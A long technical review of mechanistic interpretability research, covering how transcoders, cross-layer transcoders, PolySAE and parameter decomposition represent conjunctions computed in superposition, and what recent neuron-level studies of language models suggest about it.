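The true layer and the memorizing transcoder give the same output on *p*, but their Jacobians differ. In the layer, each of the three outputs depends only on its own input, so the corresponding 3×3 block of the Jacobian is the identity matrix. If the extra latent has weights of 1, every output depends on all three inputs, and all nine entries of that block in the transcoder's Jacobian are 1. The cosine similarity between the two flattened blocks is 0.58.

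Olah therefore added the squared difference between the Jacobians to the training loss:

$$\lVert J_{\text{layer}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \rVert^2 .$$

Computing both matrices in full would take a lot of computation, but multiplying each by the same random vector and comparing the results gives the same quantity on average, up to a constant factor. Matching the Jacobians this way removed the extra latent, but the latents for the three inputs were still slightly inaccurate.

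Olah describes the work as preliminary and notes one way training might evade the new term. A latent with large weights and a very negative bias can change the Jacobian a lot while barely firing, so an L1 penalty hardly affects it. The tanh penalty reduces this problem.

Olah also explains why matching the Jacobian exactly would be a mistake in a layer with shared neurons. If a feature uses ten neurons, the Jacobian contains one strong component for the feature and nine weaker ones for other things those neurons help represent.

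The sparse AND layer fits this description well. When only *a* and *b* are active, about ten neurons are on, and each also reads about ten other inputs. The reading for *a* ∧ *b* therefore changes at a rate of 1 with *a* and with *b*, but also at an average rate of 0.1 with each of the other 98 inputs. The same ten neurons contribute weakly to the readings of many other pairs. If we count neurons exactly at their threshold as off and include all 4,950 outputs, the cosine between the Jacobian of a perfect AND gate and that of the layer is only about 0.14. A pair latent whose atom includes the interference reproduces the output exactly for these two inputs, but its Jacobian reaches a cosine of only about 0.44, and only latents that copied the neurons would reach 1.

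Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, state the general constraint that the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian cannot exceed its number of active latents. In an 18-layer language model, they found that larger transcoders matched the layer's Jacobian less well than smaller ones. Replacements made of linear maps that switch on and off are not subject to the rank constraint, and they matched the Jacobian better.

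Low scores are also typical of openly available transcoders. In a late layer of the language model Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between a transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's. Latents that closely matched single neurons reached this score by themselves, while the remaining latents reached only about 0.05. They conclude that the remaining latents do not help explain the layer's local behavior.

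This conclusion may be too strong for a layer that computes in superposition. In the sparse layer, the encoder weights of a perfect AND gate have a cosine similarity of about 0.41 with those of a typical neuron that contributes to it. The gate would fall below the cutoff of 0.6 or 0.7 that Shabalin and Piotrowski use for matching neurons, and would also have a low Jacobian score, even though its output is correct.

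Their experiment with random seeds is harder to explain this way. They trained two transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Of about 256,000 latents, only 20,400 had a close match in the other transcoder, and 12,600 of those also matched a neuron. If most of the other latents were gates for particular conjunctions in the layer, we would expect more of them to appear in both runs.

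### A circuit with its middle step missing

Everything so far concerns one layer. Researchers who try to follow a computation through a whole model, which is called *circuit tracing*, often use cross-layer transcoders. Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) chose this design in *Circuit Tracing* because language models often repeat or amplify a feature over several layers, and a single latent can then represent it.

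*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests whether such a latent can also replace a computation that really takes several steps. The experimenters set the weights of a two-layer network by hand to compute

$$(a \oplus b) \wedge (c \oplus d)$$

from four inputs, each +1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons:

$$\begin{aligned}
e &= \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1), & f &= \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 1),\\
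g &= \mathrm{ReLU}(c - d - 1), & h &= \mathrm{ReLU}(d - c - 1).
\end{aligned}$$

If *a* and *b* differ, one of *e* and *f* is 1, and if they are equal, both are 0. The other two neurons, *g* and *h*, do the same for *c* and *d*. The second layer has one neuron, $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$, which is 1 only when both XORs are true. Each of the nine values has its own coordinate, so the network contains no superposition.

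A cross-layer transcoder with 32 latents per layer, trained on all 16 possible inputs, reconstructed both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer latents ever fired. It used only eight first-layer latents. Four of them corresponded to the four inputs for which the formula is true, and they set the intermediate values and the final output together. The other four detected when one of the XORs was false and canceled the corresponding values.

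The transcoder turned a two-step computation into a lookup table, in which the final output depends directly on *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* instead of on the XORs. A set of per-layer transcoders, whose latents write only to their own layer's output, also reconstructed everything, but they kept the second step. Their second-layer latents read only *e*, *f*, *g* and *h*, and fired only when the whole formula was true.

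### Why the loss permits the shortcut

A single layer can compute this formula because it is true for four of the 16 inputs, and a separate gate can detect each one. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}((a - b + c - d)/2 - 1)$ is 1 when *a* and *c* are +1 and *b* and *d* are −1, and 0 for the other 15 inputs. We can use such gates to compare the sparsity of several exact solutions.

| Solution | Latents used | Average number active |
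|---|---|---|
| The network's own circuit | 5 | 1.25 |
| Lookup table for the first layer, true second layer | 13 | 1.00 |
| Lookup table for both layers | 12 | 0.75 |
| The trained cross-layer transcoder | 8 | about 2 |

A complete lookup table has fewer active latents than the true circuit, so a strong enough sparsity penalty favors it. Only a cross-layer transcoder can use a single lookup table for both layers. But per-layer transcoders could also lower their penalty by memorizing the first layer, as Olah's transcoder did with the repeated example, so keeping the layers separate does not guarantee the right circuit. The transcoder in the experiment was denser than the true circuit because the experimenters had tuned the penalty to give about two active latents. Sparsity alone therefore doesn't explain why training arrived at that solution.

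The penalty also favors one latent that writes to several layers over a separate latent for each layer. Ameisen and colleagues penalize each latent according to the length of all its atoms joined into one long vector. If a latent writes equally strongly to *n* layers, that length is $\sqrt n$ times the length for one layer, whereas the penalty for *n* separate latents would be *n* times as large. Designs that only limit the number of active latents don't penalize the additional atoms at all. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* suggests measuring the length separately for each layer and adding the results. One reader had tried this on the language model Qwen 3 and found little change in how active latents were distributed over the layers.

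Lookup tables become impractical for larger formulas. A formula that joins ten XORs with ANDs is true for 1,024 inputs. A one-layer table would need a gate for each of these inputs, while a two-layer network would need 21 neurons. A transcoder for a language model may still memorize the combinations that are common in its training data.

Evidence from language models also supports this, but less conclusively, because nobody knows the true circuits. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers throughout. Ameisen and colleagues describe a model completing an analogy between Zagreb and Copenhagen. Per-layer transcoders show latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer transcoder does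 not. They accept that leaving out this interaction would be unfaithful if it also occurs in the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski report a preliminary result from two other cross-layer transcoders, in which the latents that wrote most to later layers tended to match neurons least.

### Does a different mechanism matter if the outputs agree?

Readers of the Boolean experiment questioned whether its transcoder was at fault. One pointed out that a single layer can compute the whole formula, and asked why it mattered that the transcoder does so. Lange, who had proposed the experiment, replied that the real circuit has two steps and that a transcoder is meant to show how the model solved the task, not just reconstruct its activations.

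Another reader wanted to see inputs on which the transcoder and the network gave different outputs, and suggested trying values other than +1 and −1. This reader cared about unfaithfulness only where it led to wrong predictions about new inputs. Lange thought the test worthwhile but did not accept it as a definition of unfaithfulness, because two models might multiply all numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and their outputs would match on every input.

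For an ideal lookup table, the suggested test does find a difference. If we scale the four inputs of a true case to three quarters, *e* and *g* fall to 0.5 and the network's final output is 0, while the corresponding gate still outputs 0.5.

Changing an intermediate value is a more direct test, and it works on ordinary inputs. If *e* and *g* are both 1 and we set *e* to 0 after the first layer, the network's final output drops from 1 to 0. The cross-layer transcoder's prediction stays at 1, because its latents computed that output from the original inputs before the change. The dispute therefore matters in practice even when all the normal outputs agree, because someone who used the transcoder to predict the effect of removing an intermediate feature would get the wrong answer.

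Ameisen and colleagues define mechanistic faithfulness practically, as the extent to which the replacement and the original respond alike to the same changes. On their 18-layer model, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer after a change, and the differences grew considerably over later layers. Two different methods of multiplication would also fail this test if an experimenter could change an intermediate result, so the definition captures most of what Lange wanted.

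### Testing a latent that looks like an AND

Suppose a transcoder latent has equal weights on *a* and *b* and a negative bias, and fires only when both are present. We know these weights exactly, but they describe the transcoder, not the layer. To test whether the layer itself combines the two inputs, we can compute their interaction δ, as defined earlier, from the layer's outputs.

In Olah's layer, δ is zero for every pair of inputs, which shows that the layer does not compute the gate for the repeated example. In the first layer of the Boolean network, δ is zero for *a* and *c* because no neuron reads both, so a first-layer latent that combines them performs a computation that belongs to the second layer. In both of the AND layers, δ is nonzero. The test has to use the output of the same layer whose input the latent reads, because the effects of *a* and *c* do combine one layer later.

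A nonzero δ is evidence that the layer combines two features, but not that it treats their combination as a separate case. Ameisen and colleagues found latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku that fire when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that promote sums ending in 5. Each of these latents is an AND of two digits, and covering all ordered pairs would take 100 of them. Lindsey and colleagues consider this description accurate in a sense but inefficient, and suspect it misses a geometric method the model uses for all digits at once.

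If a layer represented digits as angles around a circle and added them by rotation, δ would be nonzero for every pair of digits. A wide enough transcoder could reproduce the results with 100 AND gates, one for each pair, and each gate would pass the test even though the layer applied a single rule.

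## Can a method represent the interactions themselves?

A dictionary with a separate gate for each combination needs 100 gates for pairs of digits and 4,950 for pairs of inputs to a 100-input layer. Some researchers have tried a shorter description that lists each feature once and adds explicit terms for how the features combine. Others split up the network's weights and leave the combining to the network's neurons.

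### A product term for two inputs

For yes-or-no inputs, the product $x_1x_2$ is the AND. Let $h_0$ be a layer's activation when neither input is active, and let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the changes that each input causes on its own. Then

$$h = h_0 + x_1u_1 + x_2u_2 + x_1x_2\,\delta$$

is exact for all four combinations, because δ is by definition whatever the other terms leave over. The product term supplies what the single-input terms miss, such as the 17% of the squared change in Newgas's dense circuit. With three active inputs, adding one more term for the product of all three makes the formula exact again.

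The activities of the two input latents determine the product term, so it needs no separate latent. Representing one pair therefore takes two active latents out of 100, compared with three out of 5,050 in the dictionary with separate latents for inputs and interactions.

The formula is exact only for yes-or-no inputs. If both inputs have strength 0.5, their product is 0.25, but the AND reads as 0 in the sparse layer and 0.6 in the dense one.

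Product terms alone do not greatly reduce the number of weights. If every pair has its own vector δ, the encoder is smaller than in a dictionary with a latent for every pair, but the decoder is slightly larger. A large reduction requires pairs to share vectors. The table counts weights, excluding biases, for 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons. Its last row uses PolySAE's sharing scheme, described next, at its maximum size.

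| Dictionary | Weights | Latents active for one pair |
|---|---|---|
| One latent per pair | 9.9 million | 1 |
| Input latents, a separate vector for each product | 5.15 million | 2 |
| Input latents, shared vectors for products | 0.41 million | 2 |

### PolySAE

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, add products to an otherwise ordinary SAE. The encoder is still a linear map followed by a sparsity rule, so each latent still corresponds to a direction in the activations. The decoder first compresses the latents' activities *z* into a shorter list $t = U^\top z$, and then computes

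$$\hat h = \beta + C_1t + \lambda_2C_2t^2 + \lambda_3C_3t^3,$$

squaring and cubing each entry of *t* separately. The second- and third-order terms use only the first few entries of *t*, which we can call modes.

Squaring a sum produces pairwise products of its terms. If latents *i* and *j* are active, the square of mode *r* contains $2z_iz_jU_{ir}U_{jr}$. The vector for this pair is therefore a weighted sum of the columns of $C_2$, with weights that depend on the two latents' entries in *U*. Cubing produces products of three latents in the same way.

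For GPT-2 small, Koromilas and colleagues used 16,384 latents and 64 modes for each of the two higher orders. The modes add about 690,000 weights to an SAE with 25 million, or roughly 3%. Adding a separate latent for each of the 134 million pairs of latents would add about 206 billion weights.

The saving assumes that all the second-order vectors can share a few dimensions (64, with 64 modes), but a Universal-AND layer needs pair responses distinct enough to read separately. In the sparse layer, a neuron that reads *c* active inputs belongs to $c(c-1)/2$ active pairs, which is half of $c^2 - c$, so one mode per neuron would reproduce all the pair terms exactly. That would take 1,000 modes, but PolySAE cannot have more modes than latents because it requires the columns of *U* to be orthogonal. With 100 input latents, the second- and third-order terms can each add at most 100 directions, while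 the pair activations span nearly all 1,000 dimensions.

More latents would allow more modes, but they would also allow pair latents. The product form uses two active latents to represent a pair, while a pair latent does it alone, so a limit on active latents still favors pair latents for common pairs.

### What PolySAE gained

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with ordinary SAEs of the same width on four language models, using three sparsity rules and 64 active latents. For each classification task, they trained a classifier on the single latent that best separated the two classes. The table shows the classifiers' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, averaged over six data sets and the three sparsity rules.

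| Model | Ordinary SAE | PolySAE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 66.2 | 77.9 | 11.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 66.8 | 76.3 | 9.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.3 | 76.8 | 8.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.5 | 67.8 | 3.3 |

The average gain is about 8 points, but it shrinks as the models get larger. Reconstruction did not improve. PolySAE's error was higher in seven of the twelve comparisons, equal in two and lower in three. Setting $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ to zero turns PolySAE back into an ordinary SAE, so its lowest achievable error is no higher than an ordinary SAE's. Either training did not reach that minimum, or product terms of this form remove little of the error left by 16,384 ordinary atoms.

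It is also unclear how much of the gain in F1 comes from the product terms. Every version in the reported comparison of design choices has them. The simplest version already scores 76.0 on GPT-2 small, against 67.1 for the ordinary SAE, but it also has a different decoder layout. A control with the same layout and both λs fixed at zero would separate the effect of the product terms from that of the layout.

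The argument that the products represent composition relies partly on a correlation. Across pairs of latents, the strength of the learned interaction was almost unrelated to how often the two fired together (r = 0.06), while the covariance of an ordinary SAE's latents had a correlation of 0.82 with the same counts. But covariance measures firing together, whereas interaction strength comes from decoder weights. Random decoder weights would also give a correlation near zero, so the low value rules out co-firing as the explanation for the interactions but doesn't support the claim that they represent composition.

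The examples are more suggestive. A latent for "star" interacts strongly with one for "coffee", and both fire on "Starbucks". A language model scored how well example texts matched the combined concept for 70,000 pairs with non-negligible interactions, and 8,550 pairs (12%) scored above 0.9. But two interpretable latents that fire on the same word will often have a sensible combined meaning even if they don't interact in the decoder, so the 12% needs a comparison with pairs whose interactions are negligible, which the model didn't score.

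Koromilas and colleagues also steered GPT-2 small toward 27 combined concepts, such as "Keystone" from "Canada" and "oil". PolySAE's directions moved the target word up the model's ranking on 230 of 324 prompts and did better than the ordinary SAE's on 21 of the 27 concepts. However, they added only the sum of the two first-order atoms, without the product term. The result is evidence that PolySAE's atoms are better than the ordinary SAE's, but it doesn't show whether the interaction vectors affect the model as intended.

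All these experiments use language models, and the paper reports no test on a layer known to compute ANDs.

### A product can come from the data

Even on a known layer, a dictionary could fit well by representing an interaction that the layer doesn't compute. Suppose a layer copies its inputs, and one of them, *c*, is 1 exactly when *a* and *b* both are. A dictionary could represent *c* with its own latent or with the product of the latents for *a* and *b*. Both reconstruct the layer perfectly, but when *c* is 1, the product needs two active latents instead of three. A sparsity limit would therefore favor the product, even though the layer only copies its inputs. Either an earlier layer computed the conjunction, or the three features occur together in the data.

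Explicit products make this mistake easy to test for. The fitted vector for *a* and *b* predicts the layer's δ. If we vary *a* and *b* in the layer's input and hold *c* fixed, the copying layer gives a δ of zero, which refutes the prediction. On the random AND layers, an experimenter could check all 4,950 predictions.

### Claflin's integration components

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, proposes that networks encode both features and the ways they combine, and trains an architecture with a component for each. An SAE with 50,000 latents, 1,024 of them active, represents the features. A second component reads the latents and adds a linear term and a pairwise term to the reconstruction. To compute the pairwise term, it gives each latent a list of 300 numbers and sums the products of these lists over all pairs of active latents, so the pairs share a small set of interactions,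 much as in PolySAE.

On a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, an open language model, joint training lowered the reconstruction error from 0.275 to 0.162, which Claflin reports as a 41.3% improvement. Claflin also replaced the original activations with reconstructions and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The whole second part reduced this change by 51.9% (the abstract gives 51.6%). The linear component alone reduced it by 50.9% and the product component alone by 8.6%, so adding the products to the linear component improved the reduction by only one percentage point.

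The linear component is weak evidence for interactions. In the published equations, it adds one weighted sum of latents to another, which is equivalent to a single linear decoder. If both sums use the same active latents, the component cannot represent anything that an ordinary SAE's decoder couldn't, so its benefit must come from how the system trains. Claflin suggests that a much larger SAE could learn much of the linear improvement, and that the large overlap between the two components may mean most feature computation is low-order.

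The evidence for the products comes from an earlier version, trained in two stages. Claflin trained another SAE on the 300 numbers and chose the latent that responded most selectively to texts varying in formality and emotion. Clamping it changed the model's word preferences in a way that depended on both properties together (p = 0.027). But this was one latent chosen from 7,500, and its meaning remained unclear. Judging by the texts that most strongly activated them, such latents mostly responded to words like "that" or to punctuation. Claflin did not test a layer with known ANDs either.

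### Splitting the weights instead

Parameter decomposition avoids having to choose a form for the interactions, because it keeps the network's own nonlinearity. In the version that Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, introduced, each weight matrix becomes a sum of simple pieces,

$$W \approx \sum_c U_cV_c^\top.$$

Each piece reads the input along one direction, $V_c$, and writes along another, $U_c$. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate computations that share neurons.

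A small auxiliary network estimates how important each piece is on each input, from 0 to 1. Training scales every piece by a random factor between its importance and 1, and requires the original network's output to stay the same. A piece with importance 0 must therefore be removable, wholly or partly, in any combination with other unimportant pieces. A separate penalty pushes the importances down, so that each input uses few pieces.

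On a layer that computes ANDs, the method would most obviously split the input weights into one piece per input. With three of 100 inputs active, only three pieces would matter at a time. This would describe the input weights correctly and very briefly, but it would not list the ANDs. Inputs combine in the ReLUs, which the method leaves intact, so we would still have to work out what the pieces do together.

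### Results on small models

Bushnaq and colleagues first recovered the weights of networks that store 5 features in 2 dimensions and 40 in 10. The recovered pieces matched the true weight columns almost perfectly in direction and length. Storage is an easy case, though. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) points out that each weight in these networks serves only one feature, so the circuits don't overlap. It therefore proposes a test network whose circuits share weights, but its outputs are weighted sums of its inputs, with no conjunctions.

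A closer test is the network from *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, which computes 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues split its input weights into 100 pieces, one per input, each connected to the same neurons as in the original network. The output weights stayed in a single block of rank 50, which was active whenever any input was. That paper's method, the first for parameter decomposition, had split the output weights into about 100 pieces.

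Bushnaq and colleagues think the single block is right and attribute the earlier result to a badly chosen limit on active pieces. But they had been unsure beforehand which answer to expect, so the output weights did not provide an independent check. The new method's result also depends on the strength of the penalty on importance. When the penalty was too weak, several pieces served the same input, and when it was too strong, the output block broke up into roughly one piece per input. Bhagat and colleagues traced this network's advantage to mixing between its inputs, so the network is probably not an example of computation in superposition.

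The network trained on the fourth power of the error is a better test, because its code and readout are known. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* says its authors "can and will" try parameter decomposition on it, but reports no results. They also trained a version with inputs embedded along random directions, which is a harder setting for these methods, and that network learned the same solution. Success on either version would show that a method can separate computations that share neurons, but it would not test conjunctions, because each output depends on only one input.

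### Interactions between pieces of weights

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied the idea to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They ended with about 10,000 pieces in use, and an average of 205 mattered for each token. Besides removing pieces at random, they searched for the combination of unimportant pieces whose removal did the most damage.

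Requiring unimportant pieces to be removable in any combination guards against fitting the data instead of the network. Without this requirement, a decomposition could contain one piece of weights for every training example, chosen to give the right output on that example alone. It would reproduce every output and reveal nothing about the mechanism. The requirement rules this out because the pieces for other examples would disturb the output if they were left in. It is only partly effective so far. After 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, the divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83, but after 160 steps it was 25.

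*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* acknowledges that its circuit diagrams show how strongly one piece influences another but not the function that connects them. As a first step, it measures how much two pieces interact in an MLP layer by multiplying how much they connect to the same neurons by how often they are strongly active together. A piece's interaction with itself is set to 1. Most values between different pieces were much smaller, which the paper cautiously describes as encouraging.

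This measure can be misleading, as the AND layers show. Suppose each input has its own piece and three of the 100 inputs are active. Two pieces score about 0.016 in the dense circuit and 0.002 in the sparse layer, mainly because any two particular inputs are rarely active together. Both layers compute the AND of every pair, but by the paper's guideline, values so far below 1 mean that the pieces hardly interact. As the paper notes, the measure also does not account for the effect on the output. Measuring δ for pairs of pieces on inputs where both are active would detect these interactions, however rare they are.

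## Do the MLP layers of language models behave like these models?

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries on the 512-neuron MLP layer of a one-layer transformer, and many of the latents look like conjunctions. Some, which they call token-in-context features, fire on a particular word in a particular kind of text, such as "the" in mathematical prose. One of the larger dictionaries has more than a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context. Smaller dictionaries tend to have one latent for the word or the context, which splits into more specific latents in larger dictionaries.

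The layer could well compute such conjunctions. Its input includes the current word, and attention can add information about the surrounding text. But an SAE with enough latents learns pair latents even when the layer only copies its inputs, and the largest dictionary here had 256 latents per neuron. Bricken and colleagues used more latents than neurons because they already believed the layer was in superposition. We therefore can't infer from the number of latents how many features the layer computes.

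They take no position on whether models consist of features or whether features are just a convenient description, though they count the appearance of similar features in different models as evidence for the first view. This evidence is weak for token-in-context latents, because two models trained on similar text receive the same common combinations of word and subject. SAEs could find those combinations in both models even if neither model treated them specially.

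A direct test would be easy in a model with one MLP layer. We would measure the interaction δ by comparing "the" in mathematics, "the" elsewhere, other words in mathematics and other words elsewhere. Since no layer follows, *R*δ is the interaction's effect on the scores of possible next words, apart from any final normalization. "The" raises the scores of nouns and a mathematical context raises the scores of mathematical words, so their separate contributions can already favor "theorem". The conjunction is useful only where the right scores differ from the sum of these contributions.

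### Neurons with one main job

In the sparse random construction with 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, each neuron contributes to about 50 unrelated ANDs. If language models computed this way, most of their neurons should be hard to describe. They seemed to be in 2023, when Bricken and colleagues rated neurons on a 14-point interpretability scale and the median neuron scored 0.

However, such neurons can arise without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that they appear whenever a network stores features at right angles to each other but not along the neurons' axes. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and individual neurons still responded to unrelated things.

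They explain this with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, only one of which is present at a time. Each feature has a different correct next word. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the model predicts that feature's word perfectly but splits its probability evenly among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it fires for two features, the model always splits its probability between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69, so training favors a neuron that fires for two features.

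More recent work finds neurons much easier to describe. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) reports a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, which treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata argues that most apparent mixtures arise when a neuron's original job branches into related ones. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

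Cammarata also retrained the image model InceptionV1 at sizes spanning a factor of 300, with changes to its architecture that help deep layers learn. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car. The smaller versions did not contain more arbitrary mixtures, as they should have if networks pack unrelated features together when they run short of neurons. This is better evidence against arbitrary packing than the audit's percentages, because it compares networks of different sizes.

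Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how one counts weak activations and what one regards as a single job. An earlier project of Cammarata's found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but in a different model, GPT-2 XL. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi points out that the two figures are not directly comparable. A more comparable figure is about 70%, the share of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons in which Cammarata now finds one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

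A neuron with one main job can still compute a conjunction. In an example thezvi quotes, Cammarata describes a neuron that tracks a feeling of righteousness when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. This neuron combines several conditions, much as a neuron in the plain design does. The plain design is wasteful only if a layer needs the AND of every pair. If a language model needs only a small selection of conjunctions, it may be able to give many of them their own neurons.

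### What a neuron adds to the output

Cammarata's audit mainly concerns what makes neurons fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what each neuron contributes to the model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" when a prompt concerns either John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or the writer of the fourth Gospel. The two triggers are unrelated, but both lead to the same word, so using one neuron instead of two doesn't cause the interference that comes with superposition. The neuron acts like an OR of two conjunctions, as in the formulas that Adler and colleagues trained networks to evaluate.

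A neuron in the sparse AND layer, by contrast, has positive readout weights for about 50 pairs and raises all their readings whenever it fires. The result from Shone and Dunlap is evidence against this kind of sharing if their method can detect it. The method might miss it, because a sum of 50 equally strong directions could look like no concept at all rather than like two unrelated ones.

Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. The random constructions use many neurons to compute each AND too, but those neurons have nothing else in common. The language model seems to distribute computation across its neurons in a more orderly way.

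Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its neurons for each word. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of those neurons' activations at each step, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. The sparse AND layer would pass the same test, since only about 28 of its 1,000 neurons fire when three inputs are active. Newgas's dense circuit would fail it, because about 420 of its neurons fire with almost equal strength and the test would leave only 78 of them.

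This makes it less likely that a language model does most of its computation through weak activations in many neurons. But the loss is averaged over text, so a rare conjunction could depend on weak activations without affecting the average much.

Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later neurons it affects, and grouped similar circuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron in the sparse AND layer would have dozens, one for each pair of inputs that can activate it. Some of the language model's neurons were mixed, however, and one neuron for "Colorado" had a rare mode for "Tornado". Sharing a neuron does the least harm when its two uses seldom coincide, so we should look for superposition in rare modes.

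Predictions based on descriptions of neurons were 95% accurate at distinguishing passages on which the neurons fired from random text. This is an easy test for a neuron that computes an AND. Random text rarely meets either condition, so a description that mentioned only one could do almost as well. Testing whether a description captures both conditions requires passages that meet exactly one.

### Behavior controlled by a few hundred neurons

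We can also start from a behavior and count the neurons it requires. Arora, Wu and colleagues did this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model should score "are" above "is" after "The parents". They used 300 pairs of sentences to estimate each neuron's effect on the difference between the two verbs' scores. Then they kept the neurons with the largest effects, replaced all other MLP activations with their averages, and tested the modified model on 40 new pairs.

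About 100 neurons were enough to control the behavior. A circuit of about 200 preserved almost all of the original score difference, and removing those neurons from the full model eliminated almost all of it. Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each word. The model has 32 MLP layers of 14,336 neurons, or about 459,000 in total.

Circuits made of SAE latents were no smaller than circuits made of neurons. Earlier comparisons had favored SAEs partly because they tested SAE latents against the coordinates of the MLP's output instead of its neurons. Each output coordinate mixes contributions from all the neurons in the layer, and circuits made of output coordinates were about 100 times as large as circuits made of neurons. Neurons still did somewhat worse than SAE latents when ranked with the usual method, integrated gradients, but a newer ranking method, RelP, closed the gap.

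The two AND layers would give very different results in this experiment. Suppose we keep x₂ present and compare inputs with and without x₁. In the sparse layer, the ten neurons that read both inputs account for the whole change in the readout of x₁ AND x₂. In the dense layer, the 190 neurons with a negative weight on x₁ and a positive one on x₂ account for 60% of the change, and reaching 90% takes about 610 of the 1,000 neurons. The agreement circuit looks much more like the sparse layer.

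This doesn't show that the neurons are dedicated to agreement, because each of the ten neurons in the sparse layer also serves about 50 ANDs. Agreement is also so common in text that dedicating neurons to it would be useful. The second task that Arora and colleagues studied is closer to the question. To name the capital of the state a city is in, the model has to work out the state first. They found small sets of neurons for such steps and could change the model's answer by intervening on them. These neurons represent an intermediate result, but the experiment didn't measure how many other results depend on them.

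### Gated neurons and noise

Llama and Qwen use a different kind of neuron from the toy layers. Each neuron forms two weighted sums of its inputs, *g* and *u*, and outputs

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1 + e^{-g}},$$

where SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. If *g* depends only on x₁ and *u* only on x₂, the output is proportional to their product when both inputs are yes-or-no. A single gated neuron therefore computes an AND without needing a bias.

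Gating also makes random layers better at computing ANDs. Let $w_{ij}$ and $v_{ij}$ be the weights from input *j* into the two sums of neuron *i*, all drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. To read the AND of inputs *k* and *l* from *d* neurons, we use the readout weights

$$r_i = \frac{w_{ik}v_{il} + w_{il}v_{ik}}{d}.$$

SiLU(*g*) is *g*/2 plus a function that has the same value at *g* and −*g*. The second part averages to zero in the readout, so the expected reading is exactly 1 when both inputs are active and 0 otherwise, however many other inputs are active. The sign readout for a random ReLU layer doesn't have this property.

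When neither *k* nor *l* is active but *s* other inputs are, the typical error is between $s/\sqrt{2d}$ and $s/\sqrt d$, depending on the scale of the gate's weights. For a random ReLU layer, it is $s\sqrt{\pi/d}$. The table gives the errors for a layer as wide as Llama 3.1 8B's.

| Active inputs | Random ReLU layer | Random gated layer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.02–0.03 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.06–0.08 |
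| 64 | 0.95 | 0.38–0.53 |

With ten active features, the ANDs would be clearly readable. With 64, the number of latents that Koromilas and colleagues allowed in their SAEs, the errors would often be too large for later layers to use the results. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that each input has its own coordinate. It also assumes random weights, whereas a trained layer could reduce the errors for the conjunctions it needs.

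The noise is one reason Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, the vector that passes from layer to layer. Linsefors sees much more need for compression there than in the MLP neurons. If this is right, language models store features in superposition without computing them that way.

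Linsefors also notes that the parameter decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues found fewer active pieces of MLP weights than there are MLP neurons. This is weaker evidence than the noise, because the input weights of a layer that computes 4,950 ANDs of 100 inputs would most naturally split into only 100 pieces, one per input.

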